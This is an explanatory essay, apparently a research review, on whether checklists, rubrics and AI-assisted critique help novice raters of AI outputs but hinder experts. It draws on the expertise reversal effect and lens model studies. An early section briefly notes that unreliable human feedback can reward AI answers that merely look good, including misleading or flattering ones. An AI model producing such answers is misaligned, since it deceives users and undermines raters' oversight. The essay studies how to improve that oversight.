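# Do Structured Oversight Protocols Help Novice Raters but Hinder Expert Ones?

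## What are structured oversight protocols, and who counts as a novice or an expert?

A structured oversight protocol is any fixed procedure or aid that sets what a rater examines, in what order, or how the rater combines the parts of the judgement into a verdict. A rater is a person who judges the quality or correctness of a piece of work, usually the output of an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Examples include checklists, scoring guides, and procedures in which a second AI points out possible faults before the rater decides.

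AI companies use such protocols with raters who range from lawyers and physicians to people with no special knowledge of what they read. Experiments on learning have found that guidance which helps beginners can hinder people who already know the subject, which psychologists call the expertise reversal effect. If judging works the same way, a checklist that makes a lay rater more accurate could make a specialist less accurate. Few studies have measured both groups with and without the same protocol, so much of the evidence is indirect.

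### How human ratings reach an AI model

Developers use ratings to train models and to test them. The standard training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) sets out in outline. A model writes two answers to the same prompt and a person picks the better one. Many such choices train a second model, the reward model, to give every answer a number, under the assumption that

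P(the rater prefers answer 1) = σ(r₁ − r₂),

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two answers and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards mean a 50% chance; a lead of 2 means about 88%. The developer then trains the original model to write answers that earn high rewards. Much of what a rater thinks gets lost on the way. Some developers let raters mark on a five- or eight-point scale how much better one answer is, but according to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), they often still reduce the mark to a plain "this one won" before training the reward model.

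*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) uses leaked OpenAI documents to describe the daily work of hundreds of contractors who rate ChatGPT's replies. They read a real user's prompt, summarise what they believe the user wants, and then rate and critique a set of replies. The summary step is already a form of structure, because contractors have to decide what the user wanted before they judge any reply.

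The reward model learns mistakes that raters share, whereas random slips tend to cancel out over thousands of ratings. Shared mistakes become a serious problem once outputs are hard to check. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the example of a model that writes code for people who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, warns that unreliable feedback can reward answers that merely look good, including misleading or flattering ones. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people judge AI outputs that they could not reliably judge unaided. Specialists need these methods too. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) notes that AI solutions are often difficult to verify even for experts in the field.

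### One medical answer, judged five ways

A user asks a chatbot which medicines for postpartum depression (depression after childbirth) they can buy. The chatbot replies that there are many options, recommends talking to a doctor, midwife or health visitor, lists symptoms to watch for, and mentions self-help, talking therapy and antidepressants as possible treatments. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses this exchange to illustrate different methods of scoring whether a medical answer is complete. AI models did the scoring in that paper, but a human rater could use the same methods. The table shows what that rater would do. Its sample checklist points, claim and critique are invented.

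| Procedure | What the rater sees | What the rater does | What the rater hands in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | The question and the answer | Reads both and forms one judgement | One score |
| Checklist | The same, plus a list of points, such as "says that antidepressants need a prescription" and "says when to seek urgent help" | Looks for each point in turn | A yes or no for each point |
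| Rubric | The same, plus written criteria with points or a description of each level | Matches the answer to a level on each criterion | One level per criterion |
| Decomposition | The answer, cut into single claims, such as "talking therapy is a treatment for postpartum depression" | Checks each claim against medical sources | A verdict on each claim |
| AI assistance | The question and answer, plus material from an AI, such as a note that the answer gives no advice on emergencies | Weighs the AI's material and decides how far to trust it | One score |

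Raters who give an overall rating weigh an answer's strengths and flaws entirely in their heads. On the three-point scale that DeLucia and colleagues adopted from earlier work, 1 means that something of great clinical significance is missing, 2 means that something minor is missing, and 3 means that nothing is. Choosing the better of two answers, as raters do in RLHF, is also an overall judgement.

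With a checklist, arithmetic replaces part of that weighing. DeLucia and colleagues scored each answer by the share of checklist points it met, so an answer that met three out of four scored 0.75. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese medical AI, physicians marked as many as 30 points as met or not met for a single answer.

Rubrics allow finer grades. *Assessing The Potential Of Mid-Sized Language Models For Clinical QA* (2024) had physicians score answers on six dimensions. On the one for errors, a 5 meant no medical errors, a 4 meant one, and so on down to a 1 for four or more. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the usual way of combining such scores as a weighted sum:

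score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ,

where each s is the score on one criterion and each w is its weight. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 0.5, completeness 0.3 and clarity 0.2. An answer with a 4, a 2 and a 5 then gets 2.0 + 0.6 + 1.0 = 3.6. The weights come from whoever designed the rubric. A physician who thinks that one missing warning makes the whole answer dangerous can lower the completeness score to 1, which moves the total only to 3.3.

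Researchers use the word "rubric" loosely, often for lists of yes-or-no points, as in *ClinConsensus*. According to Shan and Shao, yes-or-no lists are easy to add up but coarse, free-text critiques are expressive but hard to turn into a number, and scales that describe each level fall in between.

Decomposition means splitting one judgement into smaller questions and combining the answers. Checklists and rubrics do this too, but they are based on what a good answer should contain, while a claim-by-claim check covers only what the given answer does contain. In *VISTA* (2025), for example, linguistics students judged single factual claims from AI responses against reference documents. Every sentence in the postpartum answer could pass such a check even though the answer omits the one warning the patient needed.

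AI assistance can range from raw evidence to a finished verdict. Jain and colleagues built a fact-checking assistant that could show human raters search results, quotations from web pages, its reasoning, its verdict and a confidence figure, and they tested various combinations of these. Recchia and colleagues describe two other forms. In critique, a model writes out possible flaws in an answer. In debate, two models argue and the rater judges which is right.

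### Three things that "expertise" can mean

Here, novice and expert describe how much a rater knows about the subject being judged. A psychiatrist is an expert on the postpartum answer but a novice on a tax memo. Expertise is a matter of degree. *ClinConsensus*, for example, compared 90 physicians, 80 of them still residents, with 45 who were all attending physicians or more senior. A study with residents as its novices addresses a different question from one with lay raters as its novices.

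Practice at the rating task is different from knowledge of the subject. A lawyer on the first day of grading AI memos has much knowledge and no practice, while a contractor who has rated chatbot replies for two years may have much practice and little knowledge. Practice alone can raise accuracy a good deal. In the experiments by Jain and colleagues, raters without assistance judged 75.1% of AI-generated sentences correctly in an early wave and 82.7% in a later one, after the pool had gained experience. The waves drew on the same pool but did not include exactly the same people, so some of the rise may come from who chose to return. The comparison is between less and more practised raters, so it doesn't show how people who know the subject would have done.

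General ability, meaning careful reading and sound reasoning on any topic, is a third quality. Jain and colleagues recruited from a pool they had filtered for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking. A rater with general ability still needs some background knowledge to apply a written criterion as intended. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), one researcher applied rubrics that a colleague had developed in workshops with members of the communities concerned. The researcher, who had not taken part in the workshops, read one criterion as a ban on all embellishment, which was stricter than its designer intended.

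The skill of the rater is also separate from the skill of whoever produced the work. Researchers who study examinations often test whether a checklist can tell a skilled candidate from a beginner, but their results are little evidence of whether skilled and unskilled examiners should use one. Raters of any skill level can judge work by people of any skill level. In *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023), Google's study of its medical model Med-PaLM 2, physicians and people without medical training both rated answers, some from physicians and some from AI models. AISI's agenda assumes a model that has more knowledge of the task than any of its raters. A specialist who rates such a model still counts as an expert here, because expertise is defined by knowledge of the subject, not by comparison with the model.

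### What a protocol can change

Accuracy is the share of a rater's verdicts that match the gold label, the answer researchers treat as correct. For medical answers, the gold label is often the opinion of other physicians, so a rater who spots something they overlooked counts as wrong. A rater can also match the gold label for a different reason. When DeLucia and colleagues' AI judges agreed with clinicians that an answer was incomplete, the omissions they identified fully matched in only 24.6% of cases. Recchia and colleagues similarly complain that researchers studying scalable oversight have mostly checked whether judges reach the right verdict, and much less often whether they find the real flaw.

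Agreement between raters is easier to measure because it needs no gold label, and structure often seems to raise it. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) reports a reliability of 0.915 for the total score on a case-specific rubric, but poor reliability for some broader ratings, such as how well the doctor addressed the patient's concerns. Subject knowledge alone does not produce agreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts used a five-point scale to score AI replies on mental health, and the most lenient averaged about half a point more than the strictest. A protocol could close that gap without making any of the three more accurate. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, point out that raters may agree because they respond to the same surface features.

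Protocols also differ in how long they take. The practising lawyers in *JudgmentBench* needed less than half as long to choose between two legal documents as to score them with a rubric. The study had no novice raters, so it cannot show whether novices would save as much time.

Confidence is how sure the rater feels. AISI's agenda raises the idea of giving more weight to confident ratings, which helps only if those ratings are right more often. A long checklist might make raters feel thorough, and therefore confident, without making them more accurate, and the weighting would then give their mistakes more influence.

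### Equal benefit, diminishing benefit or reversal

We can tell whether structure helps novices and hinders experts by comparing each group's accuracy with and without the protocol. The figures below are invented.

| Pattern | Novices, without → with | Experts, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Equal benefit | 60% → 70% | 80% → 90% |
| Diminishing benefit | 60% → 70% | 80% → 82% |
| Expertise reversal | 60% → 70% | 80% → 75% |

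The protocol does the same for novices in all three cases. Only a fall in the experts' own accuracy makes a reversal. Experts who gain less than novices do not show one, and experts can suffer one while remaining the better raters, as they do here at 75% against 70%. (Small samples can produce any of these patterns by chance, so a real study also needs a statistical test.)

Most study designs leave out some of the four numbers. A trial with only lawyers can show that a rubric harms lawyers, but not that it helps anyone else. Including both novices and experts doesn't guarantee all four numbers either. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten lay people rated the same chatbot answers, but the physicians scored qualities such as accuracy and potential harm while the lay people scored ease of understanding and trustworthiness, so nobody can compare how accurate the two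 groups were as raters. Sandwiching, a common design in scalable oversight research, uses a model that outperforms unaided raters but not experts. It tests whether a protocol can raise the raters towards expert level, but not how the protocol would affect the experts.

The missing numbers concern experts, the most expensive people in the process. *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that recruiters now offer up to $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney to help train AI models and $170 for a specialist in condensed matter physics. It also reports that experts make up 30% of participants on the data-work platform Prolific. Mercor, which supplies such specialists, says it pays them $86 an hour on average and about $2 million a day in total (Angelo, 2026, *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills’*). Its contractors grade AI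 work with detailed rubrics, so experts already do structured grading routinely.

If the protocol helps novices and experts equally, a buyer should give it to everyone. If it helps experts less, the buyer has to decide whether two extra points of accuracy are worth ten more minutes per answer, which cost about $67 at $400 an hour. If it makes experts less accurate, the buyer pays for those minutes and gets worse ratings. In the invented figures, an unaided expert is ten points more accurate than a novice with the protocol, but an expert who has to use it is only five points more accurate than that novice, so the buyer loses half the advantage the higher fee was meant to buy. A company that monitors only how often its raters agree could miss this loss, because agreement may well have gone up.

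## What is the expertise reversal effect, and how well is it established?

The idea of an expertise reversal comes from research on teaching. Since the mid-1960s, researchers had asked whether the best way to teach depends on the student. In the 1990s, Slava Kalyuga, Paul Chandler and John Sweller studied this question with apprentices and technical trainees. In one series of experiments, they gave electrical trainees circuit diagrams, some with written explanations. According to *When using sound with a text or picture is not beneficial* (Kalyuga, 2000), trainees with little knowledge benefited from the text, while more knowledgeable trainees preferred the diagram alone. *The Expertise Reversal Effect* (2003), by Kalyuga, Chandler, Sweller and Paul Ayres, reviewed findings of this kind.

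### One experiment in full

Kalyuga, Chandler and Sweller's *Incorporating learner experience into the design of multimedia instruction* (2000) tested ways of teaching inexperienced trade apprentices to use cutting-speed nomograms, which are charts that machinists use to find how many revolutions per minute to set on a drill or lathe without calculating it. Each apprentice received a diagram with written text, spoken text, both, or neither. Spoken text worked better than written text. The researchers then compared the diagram with spoken text to the diagram alone as the apprentices gained experience.

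Apprentices with the spoken version saw a heading for each step, such as "Select the cutting speed". Clicking a heading played a commentary through headphones, such as which speed range to choose for bronze, while animations and highlights marked the relevant parts of the chart. Apprentices with the bare diagram saw only the chart. Everyone then took a multiple-choice test and rated how difficult the instructions had been. Between stages, the apprentices practised intensively on a computer.

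| Stage | Practice so far | Test results | Difficulty ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Spoken text far better; very poor scores with the bare diagram | Bare diagram harder |
| 2 | One round of intensive training | No significant difference | Not described |
| 3 | Further intensive training | Bare diagram better | Bare diagram easier |

The same apprentices took part throughout, so differences in ability between learners cannot explain the change. But the presentation also changed at stage 3. The commentary started automatically and ran without a break, and both groups saw their screen for 45 seconds, the time it took to speak all the text. Experience alone removed the advantage of the spoken text, though the reversal appeared only once experienced apprentices also had to sit through explanations they no longer needed. Kalyuga recommends that experienced learners be able to turn explanations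 off. For raters, this suggests that a compulsory checklist could do harm where an optional one would not.

The two versions differed in more than speech, since the bare diagram had no headings, highlights or animation. The experiment therefore doesn't show which part of the guidance got in the way.

### Why familiar guidance takes effort

The researchers explain the result with cognitive load theory. People can hold only a few pieces of new information in working memory at once. Long-term memory has no comparable limit, and it stores knowledge in organised units called schemas, each of which a person can handle as one piece of information. Kalyuga's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* gives the example of working out 25 × 25 × 4 in your head. If you already know that 25 × 4 is 100, only one easy step remains.

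Cognitive load is the demand a task makes on working memory. Intrinsic load comes from the difficulty of the material, relative to what the learner already knows. Extraneous load comes from work that doesn't help the person learn, such as searching back and forth between a diagram and a distant caption. Both use the same limited capacity, so extraneous load leaves less room for learning.

Kalyuga (2007), in *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction*, describes how guidance can either reduce extraneous load or add to it. Novices without guidance have no schema to follow, so they try things at random. Instructions replace the missing schema by telling them what to do next. More knowledgeable learners already have a schema. If they must also follow instructions, they have to work out how each one relates to what they know and reconcile any conflicts, which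 uses cognitive capacity without helping them learn.

Duplicated information can hinder beginners too. In an experiment on soldering, novice apprentices learned more from a diagram with spoken text than from the same diagram with the same text both spoken and written. The instructions in that experiment contained both copies of the information. A knowledgeable learner already has one copy in memory, so instructions that a novice needs can be redundant for an expert.

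Oksa, Kalyuga and Chandler (2010) found this effect in a subject that requires interpretation, Shakespeare's plays. They gave people extracts either alone or with a modern translation and explanatory notes after each line. Novices learned more with the notes, while highly skilled readers learned more without them. Kalyuga reports that the skilled readers found the annotated version more demanding because they could not avoid checking the notes against their own interpretations. A specialist reading an AI's critique of a legal memo might check it against their own interpretation in the same way. That checking distracted the Shakespeare readers from the text they were meant to study, but it may be part of a rater's job.

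### Boredom and loss of autonomy

Another explanation is motivation. Self-determination theory holds that people are more motivated when they feel competent, connected to others and in control of what they do. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*, an article for teachers, applies this theory to guidance. Guidance can make a beginner feel more competent, but it may make a student who already knows the material feel bored and constrained, and so put in less work.

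Nückles and colleagues (2010) saw signs of the effect among university students who kept learning journals for a psychology course, some with prompts to guide their writing. The prompts helped at first, but by the second half of the semester students with and without them learned equally well. By then the prompted students were also less motivated and put in less effort. The loss of motivation suggests that a longer course might have produced a reversal, but the study does not show one.

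The two explanations are compatible. Kalyuga suggests that overload can itself discourage learners, which would make the effect stronger. Difficulty ratings cannot easily distinguish the explanations, because a bored or irritated person may also call a task hard. Making the guidance optional would not distinguish them either, because it would both give learners more control and let them skip the redundant material, so an improvement would fit both explanations.

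### How general is the effect?

Researchers outside Kalyuga's group have found similar patterns. In *Encountering the expertise reversal effect with a computer-based environment*, Reisslein, Atkinson and colleagues (2006) taught students to analyse electrical circuits in one of three ways. Some studied a solved example and then tried a problem, some did this in the opposite order, and some worked through examples that left more and more steps for them to complete. The three methods worked about equally well on average, but students with little prior knowledge did best when the example came first, and students with more knowledge did best with a different method. A trial of a rating protocol with a mixed pool of raters could likewise show no overall difference even if the protocol affected novices and experts differently. All three methods included solved examples, however, so the experiment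 compares types of guidance and cannot show whether guidance harmed anyone.

The broadest evidence is a 2025 meta-analysis, a statistical combination of many studies, by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod. It covers 60 experimental studies, 176 effect sizes and, as The eLearning Coach's *novice versus expert design strategies* reports, 5,924 participants. An effect size here is the difference between two groups' average scores, divided by the typical spread of scores. Learning and the Brain gives the two main results:

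- Learners with low prior knowledge learned more with high support than with low support (d = 0.505).
- Learners with high prior knowledge learned less with high support than with low support (d = −0.428).

If scores follow a bell curve, the average low-knowledge learner with high support would score higher than about 69% of similar learners with low support, while the average high-knowledge learner with high support would score higher than only about 33%. Since 33% is below half, more support made the knowledgeable group's results worse on average. The evidence for a reversal in learning is therefore strong.

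The effect was largest in higher education, although few studies looked at primary schools. It was smaller in languages and the humanities than in other subjects. Many raters in AI oversight judge essays, advice and legal writing, where quality is often a matter of interpretation. The Shakespeare experiment shows that a reversal can occur with such material, but it will probably be weaker. According to The eLearning Coach, helping novices had a larger effect than withholding help from experts. These averages slightly favour keeping the guidance if a teacher has to use one format for a group with equal numbers of novices and experts.

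The averages are hard to interpret because knowledge and support are matters of degree. "High knowledge" in one study might count as low in another, and "low support" need not mean no support. If journals favour striking reversals over null results, both averages will also be too large. Kalyuga acknowledges that many real situations do not produce a full reversal, especially when novices and experts are not far apart in knowledge, and that some aids for novices do not harm more knowledgeable learners.

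### Support for learning to diagnose

Diagnosis resembles rating more than reading a machinist's chart does, because it requires people to weigh evidence and reach a verdict. *Facilitating Diagnostic Competences in Higher Education* (Chernikova, Heitzmann and colleagues, 2019) combined 35 experiments with 3,472 participants from medical and teacher education. Medical participants learned to diagnose patients, and teachers learned to assess things like pupils' understanding and classroom situations. Each experiment compared training with some form of support to a control condition without it.

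Support helped overall, with an average effect of g = 0.39 (g is nearly the same measure as d, with a correction for small samples). The effect was smaller for more advanced learners (0.27) than for less advanced learners (0.48) but still positive, and Chernikova and colleagues write that they could not establish an expertise reversal effect. The gains depended on the type of support.

| Support during training | Less advanced learners | More advanced learners |
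|---|---|---|
| Examples of solved cases or of an expert at work | 0.52 | 0.18 (not significant) |
| Acting as the doctor or teacher | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Prompts or hints | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Pauses to reflect on one's own reasoning | 0.45 | 0.67 |

Examples clearly helped less advanced learners. For more advanced learners, the estimate is consistent with anything from moderate harm to a substantial benefit. Reflection seems to have suited the more advanced group better, but the difference between 0.45 and 0.67 was not statistically significant. Many experiments combined several types of support, so the rows overlap. Each experiment in these comparisons counted as either low or high knowledge, so the two columns come from separate experiments that differed in tasks and training as well as learners.

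Chernikova and colleagues suggest that support harms advanced learners when it does the diagnosing for them, but helps when they still diagnose cases themselves. In five experiments where more advanced learners did not diagnose cases themselves during training, the average effect was −0.10, compared with 0.67 in three such experiments with less advanced learners. This difference fits their suggestion, but neither average differs significantly from zero. The researchers think that because advanced learners know how to use support, those who keep diagnosing may benefit from it more than beginners do, which would be the opposite of the expertise reversal effect.

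This could explain why the two meta-analyses disagree, but so could the way "advanced" was defined. Chernikova and colleagues coded people as having high knowledge if they were near the end of their training, had work experience, or were familiar with the topic or context. One example in their coding manual is a group of students who already knew the computer-based learning environment. Such people may still lack the schemas that would make guidance redundant. In medicine alone, the more advanced learners gained 0.15, not significantly different from zero, while the less advanced gained 0.57.

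Only three of the 35 experiments had working professionals as participants (nurses in one and schoolteachers in two). Their effects were 1.39, 1.61 and 1.35, three of the four largest in the analysis. These results are weaker evidence against a reversal among experts than their size suggests, because the experiments tested professional portfolios and training programmes, some of which taught new methods of assessment. They show that professionals can learn a good deal from support, but provide little evidence about how an experienced nurse would judge a case using a checklist.

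### From learning to judging

Experiments on the expertise reversal effect usually give people guidance while they study and then test what they have learned. Raters, by contrast, use guidance while judging, and the developer cares about their verdicts. Guidance that improves learning doesn't necessarily improve verdicts, or the reverse. For example, a list of the errors that an AI model often makes in tax memos could help a rater catch them today without teaching the rater to find them unaided. A long reflection exercise could improve a rater's later judgments but have no effect on the current one.

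Cognitive load theory still gives some reason to expect a checklist to burden raters during judging, since comparing it with their own knowledge takes effort. That effort may or may not lower accuracy, depending on the rater's spare mental capacity. The apprentices had 45 seconds and a commentary they could not pause, but a lawyer rating a memo can usually reread it, so a redundant checklist might take extra time without changing the verdict. Chernikova and colleagues found that support had a smaller effect when people diagnosed from documents or videos (0.27) than when they gathered information through real or simulated interactions (0.77), which often leave less time to think. They did not report this comparison separately for beginners and advanced learners, so it doesn't show whether time pressure makes a reversal more likely.

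A rubric may also contain information that subject knowledge doesn't provide. A physician may know every fact in a chatbot's answer and still not know whether the developer wants to deduct one point or three for a missing warning. A criterion that explains the drug's side effects is redundant for that physician, who still needs the one that defines the scoring scale. Instructions for reading a nomogram contain no such choices, because the correct reading doesn't depend on the instructor's preferences.

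Some researchers have extended the idea beyond learning. The review *Educational Implications of Expertise Reversal Effects in Learning and Performance* (2012) discusses studies in which medical students remembered specific cases better than experienced practitioners did. These studies show that experience does not improve every kind of performance. But remembering a case is different from judging it correctly, and comparing students with practitioners doesn't show how an aid affects either group. Evidence on the effect of aids comes from experiments that give clinicians a checklist while they diagnose ("Do checklists help experienced clinicians find their own mistakes?").

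"Expertise" also has a narrow meaning in this research. Kalyuga uses it for fluency in a specific type of task, so even a preschool child can be an expert at folding paper. The apprentices at stage 3 were experts only in that they had practised with one kind of chart. Most professionals are fluent in the routine tasks of their field, but rating AI answers may not be one of those tasks. The apprentices' training gave them both knowledge of the subject and practice at the task, but raters often have only one of these. Which one they have affects which part of a checklist is redundant, since someone who knows tax law can do without the legal points, and someone with long practice at rating can do without the scoring instructions.

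## Why might the same structure help one rater and hinder another?

What a checklist adds to a rater's judgement depends on what the rater lacks. Someone without medical training who reads the chatbot's answer on postpartum depression may not know that antidepressants need a prescription, and a line about prescriptions supplies that knowledge. A physician knows this but may not think of it at the end of a long day, so the same line serves as a reminder. Both may also become more consistent, because the criteria and their points stay the same from the first answer to the hundredth.

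Structure also has drawbacks. Reconciling a list with one's own knowledge takes effort, which is the drawback emphasised in cognitive load theory. A list can also draw attention away from whatever it omits. Suppose the chatbot had recommended a herbal remedy that interacts dangerously with a common antidepressant. A physician would probably notice, but if no criterion covers interactions, the score stays the same. A weighted sum also fixes how the points combine, so it deducts the same amount for missing emergency advice whether or not the user has mentioned suicidal thoughts, although the omission is far worse if they have. These drawbacks matter little for a rater with no medical knowledge, who would probably have missed either problem anyway.

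### The lens model equation

Psychologists who study judgement use an equation that separates most of these gains and losses. It comes from the lens model, Egon Brunswik's framework in which people judge something they cannot see directly from clues they can see. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) describes the form of the equation that researchers have used since 1964.

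Imagine a set of chatbot answers. Each has a score on every criterion of a rubric, a gold label for its overall quality, and an overall rating from a rater who has not seen the rubric. A researcher finds the weighted sum of the criterion scores that best predicts the gold label, and then the weighted sum that best predicts the rater's ratings. The rater's accuracy is

r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²).

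Each letter stands for a correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

- r is the correlation between the rater's ratings and the gold label.
- Re is the correlation between the gold label and the weighted sum that best predicts it. It is high if the listed criteria cover most of what makes an answer good.
- Rs is the correlation between the rater's ratings and the weighted sum that best imitates them. It is high if the rater applies the same weights to every answer.
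- G is the correlation between the two weighted sums. It is high if the rater gives each criterion roughly the weight it deserves.
- C is the correlation between the parts of the gold label and of the ratings that the two sums fail to predict. It is above 0 if the rater tends to depart from the usual weights for good reasons, such as a dangerous remedy that no criterion mentions.

The first term of the equation is the accuracy the rater gets from the listed criteria, and the second is the accuracy from everything else. The square roots limit how large the second term can be. If the criteria predict the gold label perfectly, √(1−Re²) is 0, so extra knowledge cannot help.

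Rs may be low because the rater is careless, uses unlisted knowledge, or combines the criteria in a way that no weighted sum can reproduce. Careless slips are unrelated to the gold label, so they leave C near 0, while useful unlisted knowledge raises C.

A rubric that supplies knowledge or draws attention to a neglected point can raise G, and fixed scoring can raise Rs. If a rubric with the right weights replaces the rater's overall rating, and someone applies it perfectly, G and Rs are both 1, so the second term of the equation becomes zero and r equals Re. The equation has no term for effort, but an overloaded rater would probably make more slips and so have a lower Rs.

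The equation uses correlations, so it cannot show whether a protocol makes raters too harsh or too lenient. A rater who scores every answer one point too low can still have an r of 1.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a rubric for medical answers has an Re of 0.70. An unaided novice has a G of 0.7, perhaps because the novice pays too much attention to clear writing and too little to missing warnings. The novice is also inconsistent, with an Rs of 0.7, and knows nothing useful beyond what the rubric covers, so C is 0. Accuracy is 0.7 × 0.70 × 0.7, or about 0.34.

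An unaided expert has a G of 0.95 and an Rs of 0.85. The listed criteria alone contribute 0.95 × 0.70 × 0.85, or about 0.565. The rest is C times the two square roots (0.714 × 0.527), or about 0.376C.

| Rater | C | Accuracy unaided | With a perfectly applied rubric | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0 | 0.34 | 0.70 | +0.36 |
| Expert with little useful knowledge beyond the list | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.70 | +0.10 |
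| Expert with much useful knowledge beyond the list | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.70 | −0.05 |

The two experts weight the criteria equally well and apply their weights equally consistently. The rubric helps the expert with a C of 0.1 but harms the expert with a C of 0.5, because only the second knows much that the rubric leaves out. Compared with the novice, the first expert shows a diminishing benefit and the second shows an expertise reversal.

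The expert breaks even when 0.565 + 0.376 × C equals 0.70, which happens at a C of about 0.36. In general, the break-even value is

C = Re·(1 − G·Rs) / (√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)).

The C an expert needs to do better unaided depends heavily on the rubric. With a better rubric (Re = 0.85), the same expert would need a C of about 0.59, while with a poor one (Re = 0.50), about 0.21 would be enough. A developer who finds that a rubric hinders its experts could therefore improve the rubric instead of abandoning it, for instance by asking the experts what they noticed that the criteria missed.

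### When raters have to score the criteria themselves

The figure of 0.70 assumes somebody scores every criterion correctly. Anyone who reads carefully can check whether an answer tells the user when to seek urgent help, but a rater has to know the main risks of a treatment to check whether the answer mentions them.

Let q be the correlation between the total score a rater produces with the rubric and the total that perfect scoring would produce. If the rater's mistakes are unrelated to the gold label, accuracy with the rubric is q × Re. The novice in the example then gains only if q is above about 0.49. At a q of 0.6, the novice's accuracy rises from 0.34 to 0.42, a much smaller gain than the one in the table. The expert with little extra knowledge needs a q of about 0.86 to break even, so a rubric could lower even that expert's accuracy if its criteria were hard to apply.

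Some mistakes in applying a rubric move the score closer to the gold label. A physician who spots the dangerous herbal remedy might deduct points for completeness, even though that criterion doesn't cover interactions. When experts bend a rubric this way, their scores reflect some of the knowledge that the rubric leaves out. Training them to follow the wording strictly could therefore make them less accurate.

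A study of cancer biopsies suggests that experts may be most useful for scoring individual features of a case. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes how Hillel Einhorn had expert doctors score features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rate each case's overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the doctors' feature scores did predict survival. Dawes concludes that experts are much better at choosing and scoring the relevant information than at combining it.

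A protocol for doctors like these should collect their feature scores and combine them with a formula. The same protocol would be useless to lay raters, who cannot read a biopsy, so it would help only the experts, the opposite of an expertise reversal. But Einhorn derived his formula's weights from the patients' survival times, and designers of rubrics for chatbot answers rarely have a comparable outcome to use.

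### Measured values for novices and experts

Karelaia and Hogarth collected lens model results from 78 papers published between 1954 and 2006. The results cover almost 320,000 individual judgements in 259 task environments, each one kind of judgement under one set of conditions. The 2008 journal version, *Determinants of linear judgment*, has 249 environments. The table shows the average results by the judges' expertise.

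| | Novices | Some training | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of environments | 200 | 29 | 27 |
| G (match of weights) | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Re (predictability from the listed points) | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Rs (consistency) | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| C (useful knowledge beyond the weighted sum) | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| r (accuracy) | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.49 |

C rises with expertise, as the explanation above requires, but it remains small. The experts' average of 0.17 is less than half the break-even value in the invented example. Real experts also had a much lower G than the invented expert, so the right weights would have helped them more. With the experts' average values for G, Re and Rs, C would have to be about 0.86 to reach break-even.

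A perfectly applied rubric with the best weights would raise average accuracy by 0.25 for both groups, from 0.56 to 0.81 for novices and from 0.49 to 0.74 for experts. These averages give no sign that the rubric would help novices but hinder experts.

These averages are only a rough guide. The experts and novices mostly judged different things, and the experts' tasks were harder to predict from the listed points. After adjusting for Re and C, Karelaia and Hogarth found no significant difference between the groups in accuracy or G, although the experts were more consistent. They also counted C as 0 for the many laboratory papers that didn't report it, which could make the novices' average too low. Re makes rubrics look too good, because it comes from weights that researchers fitted to the same cases they were predicting.

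C also varied widely between tasks, from −0.11 to 1.00, so on some tasks people's extra knowledge was easily good enough for a rubric to make their judgments worse. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, link real expertise to tasks that are predictable and give people accurate feedback. A radiologist who later learns which patients had cancer is more likely to build such knowledge than a contractor who rates chatbot answers and never hears whether the advice worked.

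The meta-analysis also offers weak evidence that ready-made structure can reduce accuracy. In some studies, the experimenter gave people a score for each clue, while in others people assessed the clues themselves. On tasks with more than three clues, people with ready-made scores were more consistent (0.83 against 0.75) but less accurate (0.46 against 0.62). The weights they gave the clues also matched the task less well. These were different studies of different tasks, so something other than the ready-made scores may explain the gap.

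### Why a model of a judge can beat the judge

Psychologists found decades ago that a weighted sum fitted to a judge's own ratings often predicts the truth better than the judge does. Its accuracy is G × Re. It keeps the judge's weights, right or wrong, but leaves out both the judge's careless slips and any useful knowledge that a weighted sum cannot capture. In the invented example, a weighted sum fitted to the expert's ratings would have an accuracy of about 0.67, making it more accurate than the expert whose C is 0.1 but less accurate than the expert whose C is 0.5.

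Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, tested this with 29 clinical psychologists of varying experience. Each read the personality test profiles of 861 psychiatric patients, with 11 scores per profile, and rated how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Clinicians believed that the pattern of the scores mattered more than any simple sum, so the task seemed to suit expert judgement.

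| Method | Correlation with the actual diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Typical clinician | 0.28 |
| Model of a typical clinician | 0.31 |
| Average of all 29 clinicians | 0.35 |
| Most accurate clinician | 0.39 |
| Formula that adds three scores and subtracts two | 0.44 |

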